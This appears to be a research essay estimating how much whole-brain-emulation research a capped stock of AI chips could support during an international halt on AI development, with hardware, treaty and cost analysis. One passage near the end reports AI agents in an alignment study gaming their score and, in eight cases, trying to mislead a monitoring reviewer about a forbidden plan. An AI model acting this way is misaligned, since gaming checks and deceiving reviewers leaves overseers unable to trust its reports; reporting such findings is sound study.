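The slowest kind of work sets the speed of the whole emulation, so on Binder's inputs the central fleet would run it at one to two times real time. To reach five times real time, programmers would have to cut synapse traffic by a factor of two to five, use less than half the arithmetic Binder allows, and run the neuron equations at more than half the chips' peak rate. This may be possible, since nobody has yet tried to optimise a program like this for tens of thousands of modern chips. But if a working brain needs three spikes per second from each neuron, even real time is optimistic.

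### When extra speed costs extra chips

Speed can still be cheap until it uses up the idle capacity of the chips that hold the synapses. After that, the only way to go faster is to spread the brain over more chips. If "working chips" means the number needed to do all the work in real time, then

**chips per emulation = the larger of memory chips and speed factor × working chips**

**free speed = memory chips ÷ working chips**

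Suppose an emulation needs 20,000 chips for memory and 10,000 working chips, which is within the range of the estimates above. Its free speed is then 2.

| Speed factor | Chips per emulation | Emulation-years per calendar year from every 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 2 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 2 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2 |

Up to a speed factor of 2, running an emulation faster increases its output proportionally without requiring more chips. Above 2, a faster emulation does the same amount of work per chip but finishes sooner. An operator with a fixed stock of chips would therefore want every emulation to run at a speed factor of at least 2, and would have to decide whether going faster was worth having fewer emulations.

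Memory therefore matters less than one might expect from the disputes about it. At or above the free speed, the number of emulation-years depends only on the working chips. If a better storage method halved the memory per synapse, an operator could fit twice as many emulations on the same chips, but each chip would have twice as many neurons to update. Each emulation would run at most half as fast, and the total number of emulation-years would stay the same. Saving memory would still help anyone who wanted many emulations at a modest speed, perhaps to copy several people.

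Extra biological detail would use up the same idle capacity. If the program ran at peak rate, the central fleet could update neurons with five compartments at nine times real time, but neurons with ten at only about four and a half times. It could support at most about 40 compartments per neuron, and only in real time. Wang and Aimone expect that learning and the branching shape of neurons could eventually make neurons take more computing than synapses. In that case, any speedup beyond real time might require more chips.

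#### Diminishing returns

The formula assumes that doubling the number of chips always doubles the speed. On existing machines this is roughly true up to a point. Feng and colleagues ran the same whole-brain model on 4,608 nodes and then on four times as many, and it ran about 3.8 times as fast. When they ran a half-brain model on 2,304 nodes and then on eight times as many, it ran only about 5.7 times as fast. The last doubling, from 9,216 to 18,432 nodes, made the half-brain model only about 1.5 times as fast, because each node had so little computing left to do that it had to wait for messages.

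An emulation would run into this problem much sooner, because its steps would be so short. In Lu's run, each step took at least 65 milliseconds, and a delay of a few microseconds in the network made no noticeable difference. An emulation running in real time would have to finish each step in 100 microseconds. A simple model of the delay is

**time per step = work ÷ chips + waiting time**

Suppose each step consists only of solving Binder's neuron equations, which takes 20,000 chips 11 microseconds, and waiting 5 microseconds for messages. The waiting time is invented for illustration, but it allows for only a few hops. The 20,000 chips would then reach a speed factor of about 6. Reaching 10 would take 44,000 chips, and reaching 17 would take 220,000. No number of chips could reach 20, because the waiting alone would take up all the available time.

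### What could raise the limit

#### Signal delays in the brain

A spike often takes several milliseconds to travel along a nerve fibre. A program need not deliver it before the real spike would arrive, so the chips can keep computing while the message crosses the network.

CerebroSim is built around this idea. At each step it first sends the spikes that must arrive soon, then uses any spare network capacity to send spikes due in later steps. The average delay is 76 steps, which leaves plenty of time for this. Depending on the scale, this method made the whole program 59 to 262 percent faster than a version that used standard broadcast routines, partly because each process no longer had to sort through spikes meant for others.

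Delays also let chips exchange messages less often. Lu's software exchanges spikes once per millisecond, even when it updates neurons every 0.1 milliseconds. On that schedule, an emulation running at 100 times real time would have 10 microseconds for each exchange instead of 1, and a single hop would take up the whole interval only at about 900 times real time. A chip could also load each neuron once for every ten steps, which it must do to run the neuron equations near its peak rate.

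Some connections do not allow it. In CerebroSim some spikes had to arrive within a single step, and neighbouring neurons in a real brain can also signal to each other very quickly. The software could place such neighbours on the same chip, so that their messages do not need the network. Lu's team used an algorithm that groups strongly connected neurons, which reduced traffic on the busiest network connection by up to half. But in their model only about two-sevenths of a cortical neuron's connections stay inside its own 3-millimetre block of tissue, so most spikes would still have to leave the block.

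The network's capacity could also become a limit. In the worst case, every spike that arrives at a chip would reach only one synapse there. Each chip in the central fleet would then receive about 5 billion spikes per second in real time, or 20 gigabytes per second if each spike took 4 bytes, and five times as much at a speed factor of 5. A LineShine node's links can carry 200 gigabytes per second, but only in large packets. CerebroSim's messages averaged 357 bytes, and sending them singly would use only about 4 percent of a link's capacity. Its software therefore bundles messages going the same way and forwards them through intermediate nodes. Each extra stop adds delay, which fits within the slack from the brain's own delays.

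#### Longer time steps

Lu's team used steps of 1 millisecond, ten times longer than Binder assumes. With steps that long, an emulation would have 1,000 microseconds to compute each step in real time, or 100 at a speed factor of 10. The neuron equations would also take a tenth as much computing.

Longer time steps reduce accuracy. Lu and colleagues compared steps of 1 millisecond with steps of a thousandth of a millisecond in a network of 1,000 simple neurons. After one second the voltages differed by about 5 percent, and they warn that the error tends to grow over longer periods. They accepted this error because they were matching brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds, but an emulated researcher would have to run for years. Small errors in individual voltages might not matter, since a living brain never behaves exactly the same way twice. But errors that consistently made neurons fire too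 early or too late could distort learning, which depends on the order in which neurons fire.

Detailed neurons would also need shorter time steps than point neurons, because the channels that produce a spike open and close within a fraction of a millisecond. Using short steps only for neurons that are about to fire could save a lot of arithmetic, since most neurons are quiet most of the time. But the chips would then have to process a different, scattered set of neurons at every step, which they do badly.

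Neither delays nor longer steps would reduce synapse traffic, because the number of bytes a spike moves through memory does not depend on when it arrives or how often the neurons update. Under Binder's assumptions, moving one emulation's synaptic data at a hundred times real time would still take between 700,000 and 2.1 million H100s. At the thousand times real time that Salamon imagines, it would take between 7 and 21 million.

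#### Chips built for the task

The most direct remedy would be a chip designed for brain models. Engineers have built several, called neuromorphic chips, including SpiNNaker, BrainScaleS, IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi. They are meant to run networks of spiking neurons in real time on very little power. A design that kept each synapse's data next to the circuits that use it would directly reduce the data traffic.

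Wang and Aimone think more realistic models may require moving from graphics processors to neuromorphic chips, because graphics processors work best when all neurons are alike, and real neurons vary. Lu and colleagues accept that neuromorphic systems may have potential for large simulations, but they doubt that existing ones have enough hardware for a human brain. They also expect the brain's irregular long-distance connections to cause trouble on any machine.

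In the Blue Gene/Q run in the first table, IBM's software simulated 256 million TrueNorth cores, which together held 16 trillion synapses. At the same number of synapses per core, a human brain's 170 trillion would need about 2.7 billion cores. The run was 388 times slower than real time, but that reflects the speed of the supercomputer doing the simulation and is little guide to how fast the chips themselves would be. The run also doesn't show that cores of that design could store the learning state that Binder allows for each synapse, which takes up half of his memory budget before any compression.

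## How many emulation-years a capped stock would supply

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips from company accounts, disclosures and press reports. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running by then if buyers take three months to install a chip, and about 12 million if they take six. Binder uses a forecast of 18 million for the same date, which is between the number running and the number sold.

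The stock has grown a lot since then. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the computing capacity of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian trade-press report on his estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as mid-2025 to mid-2026. Epoch AI's installation scenarios imply that makers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, which would mean about 31 million by mid-2026. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table extends that trend to the end of 2026, so its figures after 2025 are extrapolations.

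| Date | Sold | Running, if installation takes three months | Forecast that Binder uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 16 million | 18 million |
| Mid-2026 | 31 million | 25 million | |
| End of September 2026 | 39 million | 31 million | |
| End of 2026 | 49 million | 39 million | 40 million |

Binder's forecast for the end of 2026 looks about right for chips in use. In early October 2026 the world was probably running about 30 million H100-equivalents.

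That number could easily be wrong by half. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, and the totals include chips that their owners have since retired. H100-equivalents here measure peak 8-bit arithmetic, so Google's TPUv7 chip counts as 2.3 H100s, but it might not be able to update 2.3 times as many synapses.

The mismatch may favour emulations. Li's index of inference capacity (the capacity to run finished AI models) also includes memory size, memory speed and the links between chips, which all matter to a brain model. The index grew 4.6-fold while peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. If the capacity to run emulations had grown as fast as the index, a count of H100-equivalents would understate the year's growth by a factor of about 1.8. However, the index is based on hardware specifications, and in a test with one AI model, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached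 only about half the throughput that Li's method predicted.

### What a halt would leave running

MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty for a halt led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP in total, about a third of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it at a declared site and let inspectors monitor its use. Andrea Miotti's 2023 treaty proposal would also limit the computing used for training.

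Neither proposal caps the number of chips or reserves any for emulations. Under the MIRI draft, most of the 30 million could keep running existing AI models. The stock in the formula for emulation-years would therefore stay large. Several other provisions would determine whether emulations could use it.

#### Whether living counts as training

Scher and colleagues define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, among other things, and an emulated researcher would fit that definition. They define a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters by gradient-based "or other search/learning methods". An emulation's synaptic strengths are parameters, and its plasticity rules change them continually, so simply running an emulation could count as training. A lawyer could argue that remembering a conversation does not optimise anything,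 but the definition does not settle this.

If inspectors did count learning as training, an emulation running in real time at Binder's 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s would pass the 10^22 threshold after three to nine hours and the 10^24 ban after 12 to 39 days. It would need an exemption to run longer. The draft treaty's technical body could grant one for activities that its director-general considered safe, but the United States and China could each veto it.

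#### Slow links between chips

The technical body could also restrict how the remaining chips operate. Training an AI with 2025 methods requires much faster links between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished AIs to run.

An emulation that occupies 20,000 chips needs fast links too. In the worst case described earlier, each chip in an emulation running in real time receives 20 gigabytes (160 gigabits) of spikes per second. The draft does not specify how slow the cables would have to be, but it treats machines as one networked cluster once the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second. Chips on slow cables could not run emulations in their idle hours. Emulations would need their own sites with fast links, where a cheating government could most easily train an AI.

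#### Inspection, and chips switched off

One proposed way to verify what a chip has been doing is to rerun its declared workload and compare the results. For an emulation, this would mean running part of a person's life a second time, on chips that could otherwise have supplied new emulation-years. If the technical body could not verify a site at all, the site's chips would have to stay off. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring devices built into the chips are two to five years away, so inspectors would have to work on site until then.

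#### Research and new chips

The draft restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, which might include chips built to run brain models. It would also allow restrictions on connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, if that research seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. This provision is awkward because MIRI's own 2024 update suggested pursuing emulation during a halt. The emulation plan would need exemptions for both the brain science and the computing.

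Scher and colleagues' proposal would also help an emulation program by letting the technical body require governments to gather their chips into fewer sites, since the program needs tens of thousands of them in one place, and by letting makers replace ageing chips. They considered stricter alternatives, such as banning all production or destroying existing chips, which would give other countries more time to react if a government broke the treaty. They judged that the extra time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of the chips.

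### The allotment

Any figure for the allotment is an assumption, but the shares that AI companies already have give some sense of scale:

- **1 percent** of 30 million is 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI gives the same figure for Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis that xAI has agreed to rent to Anthropic.
- **10 percent** is 3 million. OpenAI used between 10 and 15 percent of the world's running chips at the end of 2025.
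- **Just under half** is about what the five AI developers with the most computing used between them at that date.

A ban on training would free only part of that last share, because the developers also use their chips to serve customers. Much of the rest of the stock does work that the ban would not affect, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. To give emulations more than half the chips, governments would have to take chips from lawful uses.

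The United States would have the largest say, because 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone there and about 10 percent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). American data centres could supply an allotment of 10 percent of the world's chips on their own, while China would have to give up nearly all of its chips to supply the same amount.

The rental price of the chips is another measure of what a government would be giving up. At the $2 per chip-hour that Binder uses, 300,000 H100s cost about $5.3 billion a year. One emulation running in real time on 20,000 chips costs about $350 million a year. Binder found that running an emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much as hiring a senior professional at $200 an hour. If only a normal working year counts as labour, it costs about 180 to 900 times as much. Chip rental prices have risen by about 30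 percent during 2026, according to Epoch AI, but a halt that left many chips idle would push them down.

### What a million chips would supply

If arithmetic is the only constraint and every chip reaches its peak rate of 67 trillion FLOP/s, then

**emulation-years per calendar year = chips × 67 trillion ÷ FLOP/s for one real-time emulation**

The speed factor cancels out. One million H100s provide 6.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The last two rows of the table instead use Binder's central estimate that each emulation needs 20,000 chips to hold its state in memory.

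| What one emulation needs | Emulation-years per calendar year from one million H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith's estimate for matching a brain's abilities) | 67,000 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s (spiking network) | 67 |
| 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s (the survey's detailed scenario, updating every synapse at every step) | 5 |
| 10^22 FLOP/s (electrophysiology) | 0.007, or two and a half days |
| 10^25 FLOP/s (metabolome) | 0.000007, or three and a half minutes |
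| 20,000 chips for memory, at real time | 50 |
| 20,000 chips for memory, at five times real time | 250 |

The 67,000 in the first row is based on 15 chips per emulation, which would give each one 1.2 terabytes of memory. That is less than a tenth of a bit for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. An emulation this small could not store a particular researcher's wiring, so it would have to be a distilled imitation. Fifteen chips is also just under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so anyone who obtained a copy of the program could run it outside the inspected sites.

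The spiking-network row describes something closer to a real emulation. Each emulation would get about 15,000 chips, with enough memory for about 7 bytes per synapse. That might be enough for a synapse that never changes, but Binder allows about 20 bytes for one that learns, before any pruning. A learning emulation would probably run short of memory before it ran short of processing power, so his figure of 50 is safer than 67.

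His figure of 250 is much less reliable. Based on the earlier speed calculations, 20,000 chips would probably run an emulation at one or two times real time, so with his inputs a million chips would supply 50 to 100 emulation-years per calendar year.

### Three sizes of stock

The next table scales these results to the whole present stock, a tenth of it, and 1 percent of it. The middle column applies whether governments destroy nine chips in ten and give emulations the rest, or keep every chip and give emulations 10 percent of them.

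| What one emulation needs | 30 million chips | 3 million chips | 300,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 140 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 10^22 FLOP/s | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10^25 FLOP/s | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.000002 |
| 20,000 chips, real time | 1,500 | 150 | 15 |
| 20,000 chips, five times real time | 7,500 | 750 | 75 |

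Binder's table agrees with this method. He divides 18 million chips by 20,000 and gets 900 emulations, or 9 if emulations get 1 percent of the chips. Using only the 16 million chips that were probably running at the end of 2025 gives 800 and 8. The 40 million he expects at the end of 2026 give 2,000 and 20. His table counts emulations, and that count equals emulation-years per calendar year only if the emulations run in real time.

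The date of the halt matters as much as its terms. The stock roughly tripled during 2025, so a cap imposed a year later might leave three times as many chips. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites an Epoch AI projection of about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. If those are H100-equivalents, which the article does not specify, 1 percent of them could run 100 of Binder's emulations. But AI systems would also be more capable by the time of a later halt, and they would compete with emulations for the same chips.

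The formula leaves out the minimum number of chips needed to hold one emulation, which matters for small allotments. If a working emulation needs 100 extra bytes at every synapse to learn properly, it would need about 260,000 H100s. The 300,000 chips in the last column could then hold one emulation, but 1 percent of a stock of 20 million, or 200,000 chips, could not hold any. Operators could move part of the state to slower, cheaper memory, but the emulation would spend much of its time waiting for data.

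### The same stock at measured utilisation

Every arithmetic row so far assumes that chips reach their peak rate. At the 1.1 percent that CerebroSim achieved, the spiking-network row shrinks by a factor of about 90:

| Utilisation | 30 million chips | 3 million chips | 300,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 10 percent | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 1.1 percent | 22 | 2.2 | 0.22 |

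With 300,000 chips at 1.1 percent, a single emulation would live through about 80 days in a calendar year.

Low utilisation could also lower Binder's estimate, which treats memory as the constraint. Solving the neuron equations for one emulation takes 2,300 chips at their peak rate but about 210,000 at CerebroSim's 1.1 percent utilisation. Arithmetic would then become the constraint, and a million chips would supply about 5 emulation-years per calendar year instead of 50. At 10 percent utilisation they would supply 43, so his estimate roughly holds if programmers do about ten times better than CerebroSim. Binder's more detailed neurons might make that possible.

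### Ten years, with and without new chips

A halt might last ten years or longer. If makers replace chips as they fail, the total over ten years is ten times the annual figure. If chip production stopped completely, the stock would shrink each year.

How quickly is unclear. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figure is controversial, while Scher and colleagues put the life cycle at only a few years. Owners may retire chips because better ones are on sale, which would not happen during a freeze, so chips might last longer than they do now. A simple model assumes that a constant fraction fails each year. If the average life is *L* years and the halt lasts *N* years, then

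**chip-years available = starting stock × L × (1 − e^(−N/L))**

Over a ten-year halt, an unmaintained stock of chips would supply 63 percent as much as a maintained one if the chips last ten years on average, and 43 percent if they last five. The table applies these percentages to an allotment of 300,000 chips.

| What one emulation needs | Chips replaced | Freeze, average life ten years | Freeze, average life five years |
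|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 200,000 | 127,000 | 87,000 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 200 | 127 | 87 |
| 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| 10^22 FLOP/s | 7 days | 5 days | 3 days |
| 20,000 chips, real time | 150 | 95 | 65 |

In the memory-bound case, operators would begin with 15 emulations. With an average chip life of five years, they would have enough chips for only two after ten years, and would have to store the other 13 as saved states or delete them. Failures would also interrupt the work. A group of 20,000 chips with that average life loses one about every two hours, so operators would need spare chips and frequent copies of the emulation's state.

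The table's figures also apply only if emulations are ready on the first day. If the halt came before AGI, they might arrive decades later. If chips lasted five years on average and no new ones were made, less than 2 percent of the stock, or about 550,000 of the original 30 million, would still work after twenty years. Together they could run 27 of Binder's emulations, while 1 percent of them could not run one. Over the following ten years the surviving stock would supply about 120 emulation-years, compared with 15,000 if makers had kept the stock at its original size. A halt long enough for scientists to develop emulations from today's knowledge would therefore have to allow chip production.

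Replacing ageing chips would take little of the industry's capacity. Maintaining a stock of 30 million H100-equivalents that last five years on average would require 6 million a year, roughly what makers sold in a single quarter of 2026. The limit that Scher and colleagues suggest, which allows for replacement and modest expansion, would be enough. But the factories would have to stay open and be inspected for decades, and a government that wanted to break the treaty could use them.

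### Which inputs matter most

The table ranks the inputs by how much the answer changes when one moves across its range and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Range | Largest answer ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s | 10 million |
| Utilisation, where arithmetic is the constraint | 1.1 to 100 percent | 90 |
| Stock | 3 million to 200 million | 67 |
| Arrival of the first emulation under a production freeze, with an average chip life of five years | at once, or after 20 years | 55 |
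| Allotment | 1 to 50 percent | 50 |
| Speed factor on 20,000 chips | 0.3 to 5 | 17 |
| Years of halt left once emulations are running, with chips replaced | 1 to 10 | 10 |
| Chip wear over a ten-year freeze | average life of five years, or chips replaced | 2.3 |
| Error in the count of chips sold | 1.5-fold either way | 2.3 |

The allotment could also be zero, if the treaty's technical body refused an exemption, and then none of the other inputs would matter.

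The level of detail an emulation needs affects the answer far more than any other factor, but most of its range comes from the two deepest levels, at which all the world's chips together could not run one emulation in real time. If experiments ruled those levels out, an emulation might plausibly need 10,000 to 260,000 H100s, a 26-fold range. The size of the stock and the share allotted to emulations would then affect the answer more than the biology would. Ten percent of today's stock could run 11 to 300 emulations, and 1 percent could run one to 30. If governments also cut the stock to a tenth of its current size, 1 percent of what remained could run three at most, and possibly none.

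## Whether that output would decide the outcome

A few dozen emulated researchers would justify the chips they use only if they changed how the halt ended. They might solve alignment before the compute cap fails, get more done than the rest of the field combined, or give whoever controls them a lead that nobody else could close, which is the outcome Shulman described in his debate with Hanson. People who call emulations "decisive" can mean any of these, and the three require very different amounts of work.

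Binder estimates that 1 percent of the chips at the end of 2025 could run 9 emulations. At his top speed of five times real time, they would live 45 emulation-years per calendar year. This is a generous test case, because 1 percent of today's larger stock would supply only 15 to 30 emulation-years per calendar year at the speeds his own inputs support.

### The people already doing the work

A September 2025 count found about 600 full-time researchers in technical AI safety, at nearly 70 organisations, and about 500 more people in policy, governance and advocacy. It left out many university researchers and Chinese groups, and included some staff who spend only part of their time on safety. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) estimated more roughly, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

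Binder's 45 emulation-years would add 7.5 percent to the work of 600 people. The number of technical researchers has grown by about 21 percent a year, and at that rate the field would add 45 living people in less than five months.

The comparison looks better for emulations if only part of the field counts. The 2026 forum post *PSA* argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, rather than studying and improving today's models. One researcher disagreed in the comments and thought a few hundred people did. If the number were 45, Binder's emulations would double it. But a halt would free many other researchers to work on aligning superintelligent AI, and they would not need any chips.

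### What an hour of emulated work costs

Binder estimates that an emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much per hour as a senior expert. Running one takes 20,000 H100s, which rent for $40,000 per hour. In that time the emulation experiences one hour at real-time speed, or five at the highest speed Binder considers, so each hour it experiences costs $8,000 to $40,000, compared with $200 for an hour of the expert's time.

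That counts every lived hour as work. If the emulation works only 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, each working hour costs as much as 4.4 lived hours, or $35,000 to $175,000. The premium rises to between 175 and 880 times the expert's fee. (The slightly higher range given earlier assumed 1,920 working hours.)

Operators could bring the premium back down close to 40 to 200 by starting a rested copy whenever the last one tired. That would suit jobs that fit into a day, such as checking a proof. On a long project, each copy would have to spend part of its day reading earlier copies' notes, which would also use compute.

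One real-time emulation costs $350 million per year, which would pay 875 experts for 2,000 hours each. That is more people than the whole technical field had in 2025. Candidates might not be hard to find, since 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, and many of these programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Most of the candidates are not yet senior researchers, but a halt long enough to develop emulations would also be long enough to train these people.

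### AI systems on the same chips

An emulation would also have to be more useful than the AI models that could run on the same chips, since a ban on training would leave existing models in use. Binder estimates that one copy of a leading model occupies 8 to 16 H100s, so the 20,000 chips that hold one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. If later models need 100 chips each, the number falls to 200. He also estimates that a model can write a 2,000-word memo, about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words), for a few cents. An emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, about a million times the cost.

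The memo comparison assumes that the two memos are equally good, and it is weak evidence about research. Better evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 report by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave teams of five AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, one alignment failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up, used it to train a small model and read the score.

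The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. It combined several tests so that a method had to improve on all of them. For every failure, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and it kept working on larger models, in one case 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20 percent. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.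 But in a separate test, agents that began from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers earned $150 an hour. For the price of one hour of emulation, an operator could buy 2,000 to 10,000 agent-hours. Each experiment took about half an hour on one H200, a chip with the same arithmetic speed as an H100. About 8 percent of the 20,000 chips that hold one emulation could have done the training for all 1,601 methods in half an hour.

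The training limits in the treaty drafted by MIRI's team would not stop this kind of research. Even counting its matrix circuits, one such chip can perform at most about 2 × 10^18 FLOP in half an hour, roughly 1/5,000 of the amount that would need approval.

#### Where cheap AI labour falls short

The agents' success depended on having a score to improve. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research whose answers are hard to check. Research on controlling a much smarter AI is of this kind, because nobody can easily check whether a plan would work.

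Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) separates the question of whether models can help align their successors from that of what people should do once models are smarter than they are. Chen and colleagues report that in 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is some evidence that models can help align their successors, but it does not show that a model could align one far more capable than itself.

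The agents also cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In most of these, the agent retrained the same model hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. No cheating method became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents reached more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. After some of its models caused cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also reported that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

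For a supporter of emulations, the strongest reason to spend the extra computing on them is that they may be easier to trust. AI labour is abundant and needs less computing, but during a halt people have to assume that it might be working against them, whereas a faithful emulation of a trusted person might not be.

### What more researchers add

Research-years do not simply add up to progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and describe it with an exponent, λ (lambda):

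**pace of progress = constant × (number of researchers)^λ**

If λ is 1, researchers never duplicate each other's work, and doubling their number doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.2, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 15 percent. Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined the published estimates in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* and found an average of about 0.2. Estimates tend to be higher when economists measure research by labour, as a count of emulation-years does. In one discussion of automated AI research, a participant treats 0.4 as a strong penalty, so 0.2 to 0.4 is a pessimistic range for the benefit of adding researchers.

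Binder's 45 emulation-years would raise the field's yearly effort by 7.5 percent, from 600 researcher-years to 645. The field would progress about 3 percent faster with λ at 0.4 (1.075^0.4 ≈ 1.03), and about 1.5 percent faster with λ at 0.2. It would speed up by the full 7.5 percent only if the emulations' work never overlapped with anyone else's.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this formula still overstates what large numbers of researchers could achieve. Under it, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, but he thinks the tools available at any moment limit how many people can usefully work at once. A factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hired, because they would have to find, install and test improvements several times over.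 Alignment may be some way below this limit, since the field is small. The limit would matter more for AI agents, because an operator could run millions of them.

### When speed is worth more than numbers

Counting an emulation at five times real time as five ordinary researchers undersells it, because a fast researcher does not duplicate her own work. If everyone on a team runs at the same speed factor, then

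**pace of progress = constant × speed factor × (number of researchers)^λ**

With λ at 0.2, 9 emulations at five times real time make progress 3.6 times as fast as 45 emulations in real time, although both teams work 45 emulation-years per year. With λ at 0.4, they make progress 2.6 times as fast. Speed therefore matters a great deal if researchers mostly duplicate one another's work.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland describe a hypothetical AI company with the same total computing as its rivals but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make far less progress should also expect a company with many fast, automated researchers to make far more. The argument is weaker for emulations, since a capped stock of computing would run only a few of them, perhaps at only one or two times real time.

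Speed is also less useful when researchers have to wait. According to Trammell, an experiment consists partly of computations that must follow one another. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips shorten each one. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect. If an ordinary researcher spends a share *w* of her time waiting for experiments, and an emulation thinks *s* times as fast, then

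**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)**

If half of her time goes on waiting, an emulation at five times real time finishes a project 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.67 times as fast. At a hundred times, it finishes 1.98 times as fast, and no speed would get it to 2. The half-hour training runs in Chen's study would feel like two and a half hours to an emulation at five times real time, and about two days at a hundred times. She could use the wait to plan the next run or start others alongside it, so a good manager of experiments would lose less than this calculation implies, and a mathematician who needs only a notebook would lose almost nothing.

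The table combines the two effects for an allotment of 300,000 chips. As in the earlier example, 20,000 chips run one emulation at up to twice real time, and higher speeds need proportionally more chips. Each team therefore gets 30 emulation-years per calendar year. The entries give each team's pace relative to one living researcher.

| Team | No waiting, λ = 0.2 | No waiting, λ = 0.4 | Half of the time waiting, λ = 0.2 | Half of the time waiting, λ = 0.4 |
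|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 emulations at twice real time | 3.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 6 emulations at five times real time | 7.2 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 emulations at ten times real time | 12.5 | 15.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 600 living researchers | 3.6 | 12.9 | 3.6 | 12.9 |

In work without waiting, three emulations running at ten times real time progress faster than all the living researchers in the field combined, at both values of λ. This is the best quantitative case for the view that a few fast emulations would be enough. When half of the work is waiting, none of the three teams matches the field, and at λ = 0.4 the slowest and largest team does best.

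The first two columns deserve little weight, however. 

They apply λ, which economists estimate from large research efforts, to a handful of people. Taken literally, λ = 0.2 means that three ordinary researchers would make progress a third as fast as 600 would, which hardly anyone in the field would believe. Small teams also lack the range of skills that a field contains.

### Copies of one exceptional person

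Most of the case for copying depends on choosing the right person to copy. If an emulated researcher did ten times as much useful work as the average researcher, 30 emulation-years would equal 300 ordinary researcher-years, or half the living field's output.

Copying has a further advantage if the field depends on one person's judgement. That person can work only about 2,000 hours a year, whatever the salary. Fifteen copies running at twice real time would work 60,000 hours a year, 30 times as many. They would need no training and would easily understand one another's notes. Trammell expects automated researchers to have the same advantages.

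The copies would also share her mistakes. Trammell supposes that every copy of an AI model is as clever as Einstein, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than "an Einstein and a Bohr". The agents in Chen's study showed similarly little variety. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach, and on power seeking 95 percent did. That did not seem to hurt their scores, since the range of ideas they tried had no clear relation to how well they did. But the agents could see from tests when they were wrong, and research without such tests depends on other people to notice mistakes.

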